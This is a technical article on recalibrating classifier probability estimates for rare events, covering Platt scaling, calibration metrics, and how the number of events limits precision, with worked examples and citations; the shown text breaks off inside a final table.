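# Recalibrating probability estimates for rare events, and the limit set by the number of events

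## What calibration means and how a model is recalibrated after training

A classifier is a statistical or machine-learning model that takes the description of a case (a patient, a payment, a stretch of road) and returns a number for how likely some outcome is. People tend to read that number as a probability, but it is often inaccurate. For example, cases marked 5% may have the outcome 1% of the time, or 20%. Recalibration, also known as post hoc calibration, corrects the numbers after training. The analyst leaves the trained model as it is, collects cases with known outcomes, and fits a function that turns the model's output into a better probability. This takes little computation and works on any model, since it needs only outputs and outcomes. It gets difficult when the outcome is rare, because even a very large collection of cases may include only a few dozen in which it happened.

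An event is a case in which the rare outcome happened. Events are labeled 1 (machine-learning papers also call them positives), and all other cases are labeled 0. The base rate is the share of all cases that are events. It is about 0.9% in *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026), which forecasts ice on roads from the preceding weather. Some base rates are far lower. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The company says that at rates like these, small differences in measurement can change the reported figures considerably.

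The score is the number that a trained model gives a case before any correction. A model is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives probability p, a fraction p turn out to be events. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, write this as P(Y = 1 | f(X) = s) = s for every s between 0 and 1, where X is the description of the case, f(X) its score and Y its label. The definition concerns groups of cases, so it takes the outcomes of many 80% forecasts of rain, rather than one dry day, to show that they are miscalibrated.

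Calibration is also a weak requirement. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) points out that a forecaster who gives every case the base rate is roughly calibrated. Those forecasts don't show which cases are more likely to have the event.

### Calibration and ranking

The constant forecast lacks ranking (or discrimination), the ability to give events higher scores than non-events. The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen event has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-event, so it is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ordering.

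The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with a model for ovarian cancer. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 leaves the AUC unchanged, but hardly any woman, however high her risk, would then reach the threshold for advanced surgery. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) also criticizes the AUC for ignoring the probabilities themselves, which are needed for a decision that weighs expected costs.

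The difference between ranking and calibration matters in practice even for common outcomes. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) cites a comparison of two models of ten-year heart risk on 2 million British patients. NICE Framingham ranked patients slightly better than QRISK2-2011, with an AUC of 0.776 against 0.771, but it overestimated risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, doctors using NICE Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 using QRISK2-2011.

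Recalibration addresses only calibration, not discrimination. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) proves that a correction which preserves the order of the scores also preserves the AUC, and describes calibration as "the fixable part" of a model's quality. If a model's scores do not separate events from non-events, no correction of this type will supply the missing information.

### An example with 20 events

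Take an invented dataset of 20,000 cases that contains 20 events, a base rate of 0.1%. Sort the cases by score and cut them into three groups:

| Group, by score | Cases | Events | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 18,000 | 2 | 0.011% (1 in 9,000) |
| Middle | 1,900 | 6 | 0.32% (about 1 in 317) |
| Highest | 100 | 12 | 12% |

Two further details matter. The lowest 9,000 cases contain no events at all, and the single highest score belongs to an event.

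The ranking here is good, with an AUC of about 0.93 if the order within each group is random. The table omits the scores themselves. If they averaged 1.2% in the highest group, 0.032% in the middle one and 0.0011% in the lowest, every probability would be ten times too low. The scores would add up to 2 expected events, where 20 happened, but the AUC would still be 0.93. Even a model with a perfect ordering could have probabilities that are ten times too low.

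### The calibration set and the log odds scale

To correct such scores, the analyst needs a calibration set, meaning labelled cases that the model was not trained on. *Probability calibration*, a page in the user guide for the Python library scikit-learn, explains that a model does better on its training data than on new data, so its high scores look more trustworthy on the training data than they are. A correction fitted to that data would push probabilities too close to 0 and 1.

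Holding cases back is a serious loss when events are scarce, because the model cannot learn from the events in the calibration set. Cross-validation can avoid this. The analyst splits the data into several parts (folds), trains on all but one, scores the one left out, and repeats until each fold has been left out once. But if the analyst splits a dataset with 20 events into ten folds at random, on average about one fold will have no events. According to scikit-learn, where each fold has its own correction, a fold without events leads to "ineffective calibration", because the fit has no positive cases. The usual remedy is to stratify, which means spreading the events evenly among the folds, so that each correction here has two events.

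The two most common corrections are Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve with two parameters (a slope and an intercept), and isotonic regression, which fits the best step function that never decreases. Isotonic regression can change the AUC a little because each flat step gives the same probability to a range of different scores.

Platt scaling is easiest to understand on the log odds scale, where a probability p becomes the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), also called the logit. A probability of 50% has log odds of 0, 1% has −4.6 and 0.1% has −6.9. For small probabilities, the log odds are almost the same as log p, so multiplying a probability by ten adds about 2.3 to its log odds, whether it rises from 0.001% to 0.01% or from 0.1% to 1%. In the example, adding 2.3 to the log odds of every score would nearly correct the tenfold error. The Platt curve is a straight line on this scale.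 The choice of scale affects the results. In the benchmark of nearly 2,000 experiments by Berta and colleagues, Platt scaling on the log odds was among the three best methods for two-class problems. On the largest set of such problems, applying the same curve to raw probabilities made forecasts worse than leaving them uncorrected.

### How to measure the result

The oldest check is the reliability diagram. The analyst sorts the forecasts into bins and plots the observed frequency of events in each bin against the average forecast. For a calibrated model, the points lie near the diagonal. Silva Filho and colleagues draw a reliability diagram from a table of 123 rain forecasts published in 1920. Rain followed 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, so that point is somewhat above the diagonal.

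The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average absolute gap between each bin's average forecast and its observed frequency, with each bin weighted by its number of cases. It is the most popular summary in machine learning, though *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) lists several flaws in it.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 for an event and 0 otherwise, so lower is better. The score depends heavily on the base rate. Forecasting the base rate for every case gives 0.25 when half the cases are events and 0.001 when one in a thousand is. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example in which half the questions have a base rate of 50% and half have a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who is perfect on the 5% questions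 but has no skill on the 50% questions scores 0.125. A forecaster who has no skill on the 5% questions and is only decent on the 50% questions scores about 0.1, which is better.

Log loss is minus the log of the probability given to what happened, again averaged over cases. When an event occurs, the loss is 4.6 if the forecast was 1%, 6.9 if it was 0.1%, and infinite if it was zero. Log loss and the Brier score are both proper, which means that no forecast has a lower expected loss than the true probability. Both also measure calibration and ranking together, so a low value alone does not establish that a model is calibrated. Comparing the loss before and after recalibration is more informative. Berta and colleagues note that a correction applied to the scores alone cannot make them separate events from non-events any better, so if the expected loss falls, calibration must have improved.

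Here are the measures for three sets of forecasts in the 20,000-case example, with every case in a group receiving the same probability:

| Forecast | AUC | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% for every case | 0.50 | 0 | 0.00100 | 0.0079 |
| Group frequencies, divided by ten | 0.93 | 0.0009 | 0.00099 | 0.0063 |
| Group frequencies | 0.93 | 0 | 0.00093 | 0.0049 |

(The group frequencies come from the same 20 events that serve to grade them, so the bottom row flatters them.)

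### Why relative error matters for rare events

The forecast in the middle row is wrong by a factor of ten for every case, but its ECE is 0.0009, which would look excellent in almost any publication. ECE measures absolute error, the distance in percentage points, which can't be large when nearly all probabilities are below 1%. Decisions about rare events usually depend on relative error, which is the error as a fraction or multiple of the true probability.

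An error of the same absolute size can affect decisions more when the event is rare. A forecast of 0.1% where the true risk is 1% and a forecast of 30.0% where it is 30.9% are both off by 0.9 percentage points. Van Calster and colleagues explain a decision threshold as the number of false alarms one accepts per true event, so acting at 10% means accepting up to nine. Acting on cases with a 30.0% risk brings 2.3 false alarms per event, and at 30.9% it brings 2.2, a difference that would change hardly any decisions. At 1% there are 99 false alarms per event, and at 0.1% there are 999. An inspector who accepts up to 200 wasted visits for each fault found should therefore visit when the risk is 1% but not when it is 0.1%. On the log odds scale, the error is 2.3 for the rare event and 0.04 for the common one.

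The choice between the Brier score and log loss is partly a choice between these two ideas of error. In expectation, the Brier score ranks forecasts by their squared distance from the true probability. In *The problem with the Brier score*, a note first posted in 2004, Jewson (2018) considers an event with a true probability of 1 in 1,000 and two forecasters, one who always says zero and one who always says 1 in 400. Zero is closer in absolute terms, so it gets the better Brier score. Jewson considers this plainly wrong, because the second forecaster made a fair attempt to estimate a small probability, while the first declared a possible event impossible. He recommends dropping the Brier score altogether and using the likelihood, which ranks forecasts in the same order as log loss.

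Berta and colleagues make the opposite choice and rank methods by the Brier score, because a single event with a forecast of zero makes the log loss infinite. Jewson has the better argument for rare events. In the table above, almost all of the Brier penalty for the tenfold error comes from the 100 highest-scoring cases, whereas about two fifths of the log-loss penalty comes from the other 19,900. Log loss also has a limitation that Jewson does not discuss, which is that it penalizes a forecast of zero only once an event has happened. In 1,000 cases with a true probability of 1 in 1,000, there is a 37% chance of no event, in which case forecasting zero every time would receive a perfect score.

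### Four views on where a small probability should come from

Anyone who fits a correction has to decide what probability to give the lowest 9,000 cases in the example. These cases contain no events, but their true risk is presumably not zero, and somebody may have to act on the estimate. Practitioners and statisticians take four broad approaches. Some fit a two-parameter curve, such as Platt scaling, because they think a handful of events cannot support anything more elaborate. Others estimate the curve's shape from the data, as isotonic regression does, because they see no reason why the true relation should be logistic. A third group tries to preserve the model's own probabilities, either by training it to produce calibrated ones or by correcting them as little as possible. A fourth takes the small probability from another source, such as a simulation, an extrapolation from less extreme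 cases, or an upper bound.

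## Why the number of events, not the number of cases, sets the precision

All four approaches try to make up for a shortage of events. We can calculate how severe that shortage is, starting with the simplest probability estimate, an observed frequency.

### The relative error of a rate

Suppose that each of n independent cases has the same probability p of being an event. The number of events then varies from one dataset to the next, with mean np and variance np(1 − p). Dividing the count by n gives the estimated rate, which has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). To get the relative standard error, divide again by p:

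√(p(1 − p)/n) / p = √((1 − p)/(np))

When p is small, 1 − p is almost 1, and np is the expected number of events. The relative standard error is therefore about 1/√(number of events). With 20 events, it is about 22% whether there are 20,000 cases or 20 million. The rate and its absolute error are both a thousand times smaller in the larger dataset, so their ratio stays the same.

| Events | Relative standard error | 95% interval, as a multiple of the observed rate |
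|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 0.32 to 2.33 |
| 20 | 22% | 0.61 to 1.54 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.81 to 1.22 |
| 400 | 5% | 0.90 to 1.10 |

Halving the error takes four times as many events. At a base rate of 0.1%, an analyst who wants a relative error of 5% needs 400,000 cases.

The intervals in the table come from the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of infrequent events. In *Implementation of New Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts for Mortality*, Kochanek, Murphy and colleagues explain how the US National Center for Health Statistics computes these intervals for deaths. With D deaths, the lower limit is the 2.5% point of a gamma distribution with shape D, and the upper limit is the 97.5% point of one with shape D + 1. Population size is used only at the end, as the divisor that turns a count into a rate.

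The National Center for Health Statistics also withholds rates it considers too uncertain to publish. Until the 2022 data, it withheld death rates based on fewer than 20 deaths, which have a relative standard error of 23% or more. Talih, Irimata and colleagues (2023) describe the newer rule in *Evaluation of the National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards*. It requires at least 10 events and a 95% interval no wider than 160% of the estimate.

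Here are exact 95% intervals for the 20,000-case example:

| Group, by score | Cases | Events | Observed frequency | 95% interval | Upper limit ÷ lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 18,000 | 2 | 0.011% | 0.0013% to 0.040% | 30 |
| Middle | 1,900 | 6 | 0.32% | 0.12% to 0.69% | 6 |
| Highest | 100 | 12 | 12% | 6.4% to 20% | 3 |
| All | 20,000 | 20 | 0.10% | 0.061% to 0.15% | 2.5 |

The lowest of the three groups has 90% of the cases, but its frequency is by far the least certain, with a thirtyfold range. The most certain frequency is that of the highest group, which has 0.5% of the cases. Under the center's newer rule, only the highest group's figure would be publishable.

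### The rule of three

The formula 1/√(number of events) fails when there are no events, as in the lowest 9,000 cases of the example, but the data still give an upper bound on the true probability p. The chance of seeing no events in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about −ln(0.05)/n, or 2.996/n. So with no events in n cases, the 95% upper bound is close to 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

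For the 9,000 cases the bound is 0.033%, or 1 in 3,000. That is three times the observed frequency in the whole lowest group, so the absence of events does not show that these cases are safer than the other 9,000. Showing that a risk is below 1 in a million would take 3 million cases without an event.

### From a rate to a fitted model

A recalibration curve gives each score its own probability, so it might seem to use the non-events better than a single rate does. For logistic regression, the method behind Platt scaling, it hardly does. Two political scientists, King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, studied 303,814 observations of pairs of countries, taken each year since the Second World War. Only 1,042 of them, or 0.34%, were at war. Logistic regression makes the log odds a weighted sum of the predictors, and the variance of its estimated weights is

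V = [Σ πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) xᵢ′xᵢ]⁻¹

where πᵢ is the probability of an event in case i and xᵢ is the row of its predictors, with a 1 in front for the intercept. The sum inside the brackets is the information in the data, and more of it means a smaller variance. Each case contributes in proportion to π(1 − π). Two hostile neighbors with a 10% chance of war contribute 0.09. Burkina Faso and St. Lucia, which King and Zeng mention as countries with little relationship at all, might have a chance of 1 in 100,000 and would contribute 0.00001. Other things equal, it takes 9,000 such pairs to match the two neighbors.

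When every probability is small, π(1 − π) is nearly π, and the probabilities add up to the expected number of events. The information is then roughly the number of events times the average of x′x among the events. A million extra cases with a negligible chance of an event therefore add almost no information.

Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, made this into a theorem. Standard theory holds the probability of an event fixed while the dataset grows, so events and cases increase together, and nobody can tell which of them improves the estimates. Wang instead lets the intercept fall toward minus infinity while the slopes stay fixed. The base rate then goes to zero, but slowly enough that the number of events, n₁, still grows without limit. Theorem 1 is that under these conditions

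√n₁ (θ̂ − θ) → N(0, V)

where θ̂ is the vector of fitted parameters, θ the true one, and N(0, V) a normal distribution with a fixed variance matrix V, the inverse of the average of x′x among events. Since √n₁ times the error settles down to a fixed spread, the error itself shrinks as 1/√n₁. The number of cases does not appear.

Wang checked the result on simulated data with one predictor and a true slope of 1, generating 1,000 datasets of each size:

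| Cases | Expected events | Typical error of the slope | Squared error × events | Squared error × cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.25 | 1.21 | 61 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 0.16 | 1.09 | 272 |
| 100,000 | 80 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 1,249 |
| 1,000,000 | 160 | 0.08 | 1.08 | 6,732 |

The error fell only by a factor of three when the number of cases rose a thousandfold and the number of events rose eightfold. This is close to the factor of 2.8 expected if precision depends on the number of events, rather than the factor of about 32 expected if it depends on the number of cases. The theorem predicts a value of 1 for the fourth column in this setup, and the simulated values are close to 1 even with 20 events.

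The result also holds beyond logistic regression. Wang, Zhang and Wang (2021), in *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data*, prove it for any model whose log odds are an intercept plus a smooth function of the predictors, which includes many neural networks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-invariant Optimal Sampling for Rare-events Data with Sparse Models*, extend it to models that select a few useful predictors from many. The logistic regression result already covers Platt scaling, which is a logistic regression with the model's log odds as its only predictor.

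The argument assumes fixed slopes and a falling intercept, so no predictor can turn a rare event into a likely one. Wang illustrates this with phoning while driving, which may raise the chance of an accident without making one probable. When a model ranks well, however, some cases may have a high probability. Their events count for less, because π(1 − π) is then well below π. In the example, each event in the highest group counts as 0.88 of an event, and the 20 events together count as about 18.5. This loss is small, but in a group where 90% of cases are events, each event would count as only a tenth of one.

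Precision also depends on where the events lie. Foo and Chang (2026), in *Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction*, fitted a model of infant death to records of 300,000 US births with 1,660 deaths, enough to estimate the overall death rate to within 2.5%. They then tested whether the data were enough to tell which births had a risk above 5%, a threshold chosen for illustration. Among the types of birth that might lie above it, 41% had an interval that included 5%. Yet the same model did well by the usual measures, with an AUC of 0.854 on the next year's births and about the right total number of deaths. Foo and Chang's intervals are unusually wide because they must hold simultaneously for 4,000 types of birth at 18 points in time. Ordinary 95% intervals would be about two and a half times narrower on the log odds scale and would settle more of the decisions.

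### Discarding non-events and copying events

If non-events carry so little information, an analyst can discard most of them. Wang proves that a fit to all the events and a random sample of the non-events has the same limiting precision as a fit to all the data, as long as the sampled non-events far outnumber the events. In the simplest case, where the predictor has no effect, Wang's formula shows that keeping k non-events per event multiplies the variance by 1 + 1/k. Keeping one non-event per event doubles the variance, keeping five adds 20%, and keeping 25 adds 4%.

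Wang's simulations fit this pattern. With 100,000 cases and about 400 events, keeping more than a tenth of the non-events was almost as good as keeping them all, while cutting them to about the number of events lost a good deal of precision. King and Zeng suggest collecting no more than roughly two to five non-events per event when collecting them is expensive. They estimate that this could save a researcher adding new variables about 99% of the non-fixed cost. There is less reason to limit the non-events when they are already on file. Li, Zhu and Wang (2023), in *Distributed Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, stress that extra non-events still improve the estimates somewhat, though they cannot change the rate at which the error shrinks.

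An analyst who undersamples non-events needs to record how many were discarded. Undersampling raises the fitted probabilities, and correcting them requires the fraction of non-events kept. The rule of three also requires this count, because in a region without events its upper bound on the event probability depends only on the original number of non-events.

Copying events, the opposite remedy, adds no information. Wang analyzes a scheme that gives each event a random number of extra copies, λ on average, and then weights the fit to compensate. This multiplies the variance by 1 + λ/(1 + λ)², a 25% increase when events get one extra copy on average. The variance rises because some events are copied more than others. If every event gets the same number of copies, the weighted fit does not change.

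The greater danger is that the reported precision will be too high. Software that receives ten copies of each of 20 events will treat them as 200 events and report a relative error of about 7% when the true figure is 22%. Artificial events cause the same problem. Foo and Chang consider methods such as SMOTE, which creates new events by interpolating between real ones. The likelihood of the real and artificial data together is the likelihood of the real data times the probability of generating the artificial rows from them. The second factor does not depend on the unknown parameters, so it cannot help to estimate them.

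### Whether the estimated probabilities are too low

So far the concern has been random error. King and Zeng are better known for a warning about systematic error, which is that logistic regression underestimates the probability of rare events. Their intuition is that many non-events show clearly how high the predictor can go without an event, while a handful of events rarely includes one at the low end of its range. The fitted boundary between the two therefore lies too far toward the events. For a model with a known slope and an estimated intercept, they approximate the bias of the intercept as

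(π̄ − 0.5) / (nπ̄(1 − π̄))

where π̄ is the average probability. For rare events this is close to −1/(2 × number of events). With 20 events the log odds are too low by about 0.025 on average, which lowers the probability by 2.5%. The random error is nine times as large, and it shrinks more slowly as events accumulate.

Bias can be worse at the extremes. King and Zeng simulated datasets of 20,000 cases with 0.15% events, or about 30, and compared ordinary logistic regression with their corrected version. The two methods' probability estimates differed by an average of 1.8 percentage points at the predictor value where the gap was largest. King and Zeng concluded that if events are rare enough, no sample is large enough to avoid the problem.

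The sociologist Paul Allison thinks many readers took the wrong lesson from this. *Logistic Regression for Rare Events* (Allison, 2012) accepts the analysis but argues that the trouble comes from having few events, however common or rare they are. Allison compares three datasets in which 2% of cases are events. With 20 events in 1,000 cases there is a problem, with 200 in 10,000 there may be none, and with 2,000 in 100,000 there is nothing to worry about. King and Zeng's own formula supports this, giving biases of about 2.5%, 0.25% and 0.025% for the three datasets. Allison told a reader who had 2 events among 214 cases: "With only 2 events, you really can't do anything useful." The lowest group in the example has the same problem, because it also has only 2 events despite its 18,000 cases.

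Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2021) give a further reason to doubt the claim that the probabilities are too low. In *Firth's logistic regression with rare events*, they point out that the average fitted probability in ordinary logistic regression exactly equals the observed share of events. The two claims are compatible because an observed frequency is right on average, but its logarithm is too low on average. A count that is five too low reduces the logarithm more than a count that is five too high raises it. For a single rate, the average shortfall in the logarithm is 1/(2 × number of events), the same as in King and Zeng's formula.

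Allison recommends Firth's method, which reduces bias in the coefficients and works much like adding a few artificial cases, half of them events. According to Puhr and colleagues, a model with p predictors in effect gains (p + 1)/2 events. With one predictor and 20 real events, that raises the average predicted probability by about 5%. The estimator King and Zeng prefer raises it by twice as much, which they accept in return for a smaller mean squared error. Puhr and colleagues suggest refitting the intercept after Firth's method so that the average is right again, which is a simple recalibration.

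More parameters make these problems worse. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) cites rules of thumb of 10 to 20 events per variable, and up to 50 if the analyst also uses the data to select the variables. It adds that later research found that other factors matter too. At 10 events per variable, 20 events would support two variables.

### When 20 events are worth fewer

The results above assume that events are independent and count equally. When they do not, the effective sample size is lower than the count of events, but this term has more than one meaning. Foo and Chang use "effective information size" for the number of cases times a measure of rarity, which is proportional to the expected number of events. Survey statisticians instead reduce the number of cases to account for clustering and unequal weights. By their definition, a survey of 20,000 people whose clustering doubles the variance has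 an effective sample size of 10,000. If only 20 of those people had the event, however, its estimated rate is about as precise as one from 10 independent events. To avoid this confusion, the standards that Talih and colleagues evaluate require an effective sample size of at least 10 in both the numerator and the denominator of a rate.

Clustering reduces the effective number of events. Suppose the 20,000 cases are 20 readings from each of 1,000 machines, and outcomes on the same machine have correlation ρ. If each outcome has variance σ², the total for a machine with m readings has variance mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ². This is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times the variance for independent outcomes, a factor called the design effect. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, so the 20 events give about as much precision as 10 independent events, and the relative error rises from 22% to 31%.

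A correlation of 0.05 is strong for a rare event. Once a machine has had one event, the probability of an event at each of its other readings is p + ρ(1 − p), or 5.1%, about 50 times the base rate. On average, each event is therefore accompanied by nearly one other on the same machine. In a more extreme case, 20 events that came from four breakdowns, with five events each, would give only as much information as four independent events. King and Zeng's 1,042 events probably have this problem too, since a five-year war between one country and an alliance of four would account for 20 of them.

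**Unequal weights.** Labels are often expensive, so analysts check all the high-scoring cases and only a sample of the rest. In the example, suppose they label the top 2,000 cases and one in ten of the lowest 18,000, and that one of the two low-scoring events happens to be in the sample. They then have 18 events with weight 1 and one event with weight 10. Kish's formula, named after the survey statistician Leslie Kish, gives the effective number as

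(Σw)² / Σw²

Here this is 28²/118, or 6.6. The 19 labelled events are worth fewer than seven, and the relative error of the estimated base rate is 39%. Applied to all 3,800 labelled cases instead, the same formula gives about 2,200, which looks reassuring but has little to do with how well the data determine a rare rate. (The loss that Wang found from copying events at random follows from Kish's formula too, with the number of copies as the weight.)

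If events take years to collect, the risk may drift in the meantime. There is no standard formula for this, but mean squared error gives a rough one. If the rate over the whole period differs from today's by a fraction b, the squared relative error of an estimate from the old data is about 1/(number of events) + b². With 20 events and a difference of 20%, that is 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.09, about the same as for 11 current events. If half of the 20 events are recent enough to be free of drift, using only those would be about as good.

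Drift, unlike clustering, puts a limit on precision that more old data cannot raise. With b at 20%, even 2,000 events would give only as much precision as about 25 current ones. Drift is also hard to detect with few events. The ratio of the rate in the first ten events to the rate in the last ten has a relative standard error of about 45%, so even a doubling of the risk could be mistaken for chance variation.

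## The case for a two-parameter curve

Platt scaling has only two parameters, so it needs about 20 events by the rule of thumb of 10 events per variable. The rule is rough, but a more flexible curve takes more data to fit.

The two parameters also correct two common faults. A model's estimates can be wrong in overall level, for instance because its developers discarded 99% of the non-events before training. Its log odds are then too high by log(100), or 4.6, for every case, and changing the intercept corrects this. A model can also be overconfident. *Beyond sigmoids* (Kull, Silva Filho and Flach, 2017) gives the example of Naive Bayes, a classifier that treats its predictors as independent. If it receives two copies of a predictor that correctly indicates a 1% chance, it counts the same evidence twice and returns about 0.01%. With k copies, the log odds are k times what they should be, and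 a slope of 1/k corrects them exactly.

A two-parameter curve often corrects most of the miscalibration. *Good Rankings, Wrong Probabilities* (2026) audits models that predict cancer survival. One of them ranked patients well but failed a calibration test on all five folds. Platt scaling improved calibration in all three models of the main experiment. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) applied Platt scaling to seven language models. The Brier score fell by 0.077 to 0.102 for the four models not trained on the task, and by at most 0.007 for the three that were. Outcomes in that study were common, however, so it had plenty of events to fit the curve.

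### How the curve is fitted

Platt scaling began as an addition to the support vector machine, a classifier whose output shows which side of a boundary a case lies on and how far from it. That output can be any number, positive or negative. Platt (1999), in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, left the machine as it was and passed its output f through a logistic curve:

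p = 1 / (1 + exp(Af + B))

The log odds of p are −Af − B, a straight line in f with slope a = −A and intercept b = −B.

Why a logistic curve? Platt saw that the scores of each class had a roughly exponential distribution, and Bayes' rule applied to two exponentials gives this shape. Kull and colleagues derive it from normal distributions. Suppose that events have scores with mean s₁, non-events have scores with mean s₀, and both have variance σ². The log of the ratio of the two densities at score s is

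[(s − s₀)² − (s − s₁)²] / (2σ²)

If the scores in both classes are normal with equal variance, the s² terms in the log-odds cancel, which leaves a straight line with slope (s₁ − s₀)/σ². If the variances differ, the s² terms remain, and beyond some point a lower score means a higher probability. Platt rejected an earlier method partly for this reason. The logistic curve does not require normal scores, since it depends only on the ratio of the densities.

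The fit minimizes the log loss, summed over the calibration set:

−Σ [tᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − tᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

Here tᵢ is the target for case i, which for now is its label. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives two conditions, Σ(tᵢ − pᵢ) = 0 and Σfᵢ(tᵢ − pᵢ) = 0. The first means that the fitted probabilities add up to the number of events. The second means that the scores, weighted by those probabilities, add up to the total score of the events. So given all the scores, the fitted curve depends only on the number of events and their average score.

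Owen (2007), in *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, kept the events fixed and let the number of non-events grow without limit. In that limit, the number of events affects only the intercept, and the slopes depend on the events only through their average. In a dataset of 29,812 chemical compounds, of which 608 were active, Owen replaced all the active ones with a single compound that had their average properties. The intercept changed greatly, but the slopes moved by far less than their standard errors. Relying on the average makes the fit stable, but it also means that the pattern of events along the curve has almost no effect on the fit. Two sets of 20 events with the same average score give practically the same curve, even if only one set follows a logistic shape.

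No formula gives the minimum directly, so a computer has to search for it. Lin, Lin and Weng (2007), in *A note on Platt's probabilistic outputs for support vector machines*, found several faults in Platt's published procedure. Its rule for choosing steps did not guarantee that the search would reach the minimum. A bug made it use one case's target for every case when computing the loss. It also calculated 1 − p by subtraction, which loses precision when p is close to 1. With f = 1, A = −64 and B = 0, the computed value of 1 − p is exactly zero. Its logarithm is minus infinity, which Platt's procedure replaced with −200.

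Lin and colleagues proved that the loss is convex, so any minimum is global. They therefore use Newton's method, which approximates the loss with a parabola-like surface, steps toward that surface's lowest point, and halves the step until the loss falls enough. The search starts from a flat curve close to the base rate. They also remove 1 − p from the calculation by rewriting each term of the loss as t(Af + B) + log(1 + exp(−Af − B)), and switch to an equivalent form when the exponential would be too large for the computer. On one of two test datasets, Platt's procedure, with the slip corrected, averaged 589 overflow errors and stopped at a loss of 158.62, while the new procedure had no errors and reached 157.83. The two procedures gave the same results on the other dataset. The new version was added to LIBSVM, a widely used software library, and the error that remains in a Platt curve is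 now almost entirely statistical.

### Probabilities or log odds as the input

Most modern classifiers already return a probability, and the analyst has to choose whether to use that probability or its log odds as the curve's input. The choice matters more for rare events than for common ones. A logistic curve in the raw probability can never equal the identity, the function that returns its input unchanged. As Kull and colleagues point out, it can therefore miscalibrate a model that was already calibrated. With log odds as the input, a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 give the identity, and *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) gives this as the reason for fitting on that scale.

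Suppose that the scores in the 20,000-case example already equal the group frequencies, so that no correction is necessary. Fitting both versions gives:

| Group, by score | Score before the fit | After Platt scaling on probabilities | After Platt scaling on log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.011% | 0.039% | 0.011% |
| Middle | 0.32% | 0.045% | 0.32% |
| Highest | 12% | 12.1% | 12% |

The raw version makes the lowest group's probability 3.5 times too high and the middle group's seven times too low. These groups are only 0.3 percentage points apart on the raw scale, while the highest group is almost 12 points away. A straight line therefore has to give the lower two groups nearly the same log odds, which erases the 29-fold difference between them. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) reports that the raw version cannot calibrate even a perfect model if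 the training data were undersampled. The exact correction on the log odds scale is a slope of 1 and an intercept equal to the log of the fraction of non-events kept. Silva Filho and colleagues also recommend converting probabilities to log odds first.

An even simpler correction keeps the slope at 1 and fits only the intercept. If the scores in the example are all ten times too low, this correction gives the three groups 0.012%, 0.34% and 11.5%, close to the observed frequencies. It cannot correct overconfidence, because it shifts all the log odds by the same amount.

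Kull and colleagues go the other way and add a third parameter. Their beta calibration sets the log odds to

a ln s − b ln(1 − s) + c

where s is the model's probability. When a equals b, this is Platt scaling on log odds. Allowing them to differ lets the curve bend differently near 0 and near 1. Kull and colleagues compared the methods on 41 datasets. For one version of AdaBoost, a classifier that combines many simple rules, beta calibration had an average rank of 1.27 by log loss and ordinary Platt scaling 2.41, out of four options that included no correction. Those results carry over poorly to rare events. The Platt scaling in the comparison used raw probabilities, and the experimenters treated the largest class in each dataset as the event.

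The third parameter also has almost no effect on small probabilities. When s is small, −ln(1 − s) is nearly equal to s. Raising b from 1 to 5 adds 2.8 to the log odds at a score of 50%, 0.5 at 12%, and only 0.004 at 0.1%. Beta calibration can reshape the top of the curve, but below about 1% the curve is still a straight line in the log of the score, with slope a. If the true relation bends there, the third parameter will not capture it.

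### Precision along the curve

Wang's theorem shows how the error varies with the score, as well as how it shrinks with the number of events. Suppose the scores x are normally distributed, with mean 0 for non-events, mean 1 for events, and variance 1 in both groups. This model ranks moderately well, with an AUC of 0.76. By the derivation above, the true log odds are x plus a constant, so the logistic shape is exactly right.

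The Wang variance matrix is the inverse of the average of x′x among the events, where the row x is (1, x). Events have a mean score of 1 and a mean squared score of 1² + 1 = 2. The average and its inverse are therefore

[1 1; 1 2] and [2 −1; −1 1]

with a semicolon between rows. The fitted log odds at score x are the intercept plus x times the slope. Their variance is (2 − 2x + x²)/events, or

(1 + (x − 1)²) / events

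The 1 comes from uncertainty about the overall level, and (x − 1)² comes from uncertainty about the slope. The curve is most precise at the average score of the events, and the error grows in both directions from there because an error in the slope has a larger effect farther from that average.

| Score x | Events expected below x, out of 20 | 95% range for the odds, 20 events | 95% range for the odds, 200 events |
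|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | within a factor of 1.55 | 1.15 |
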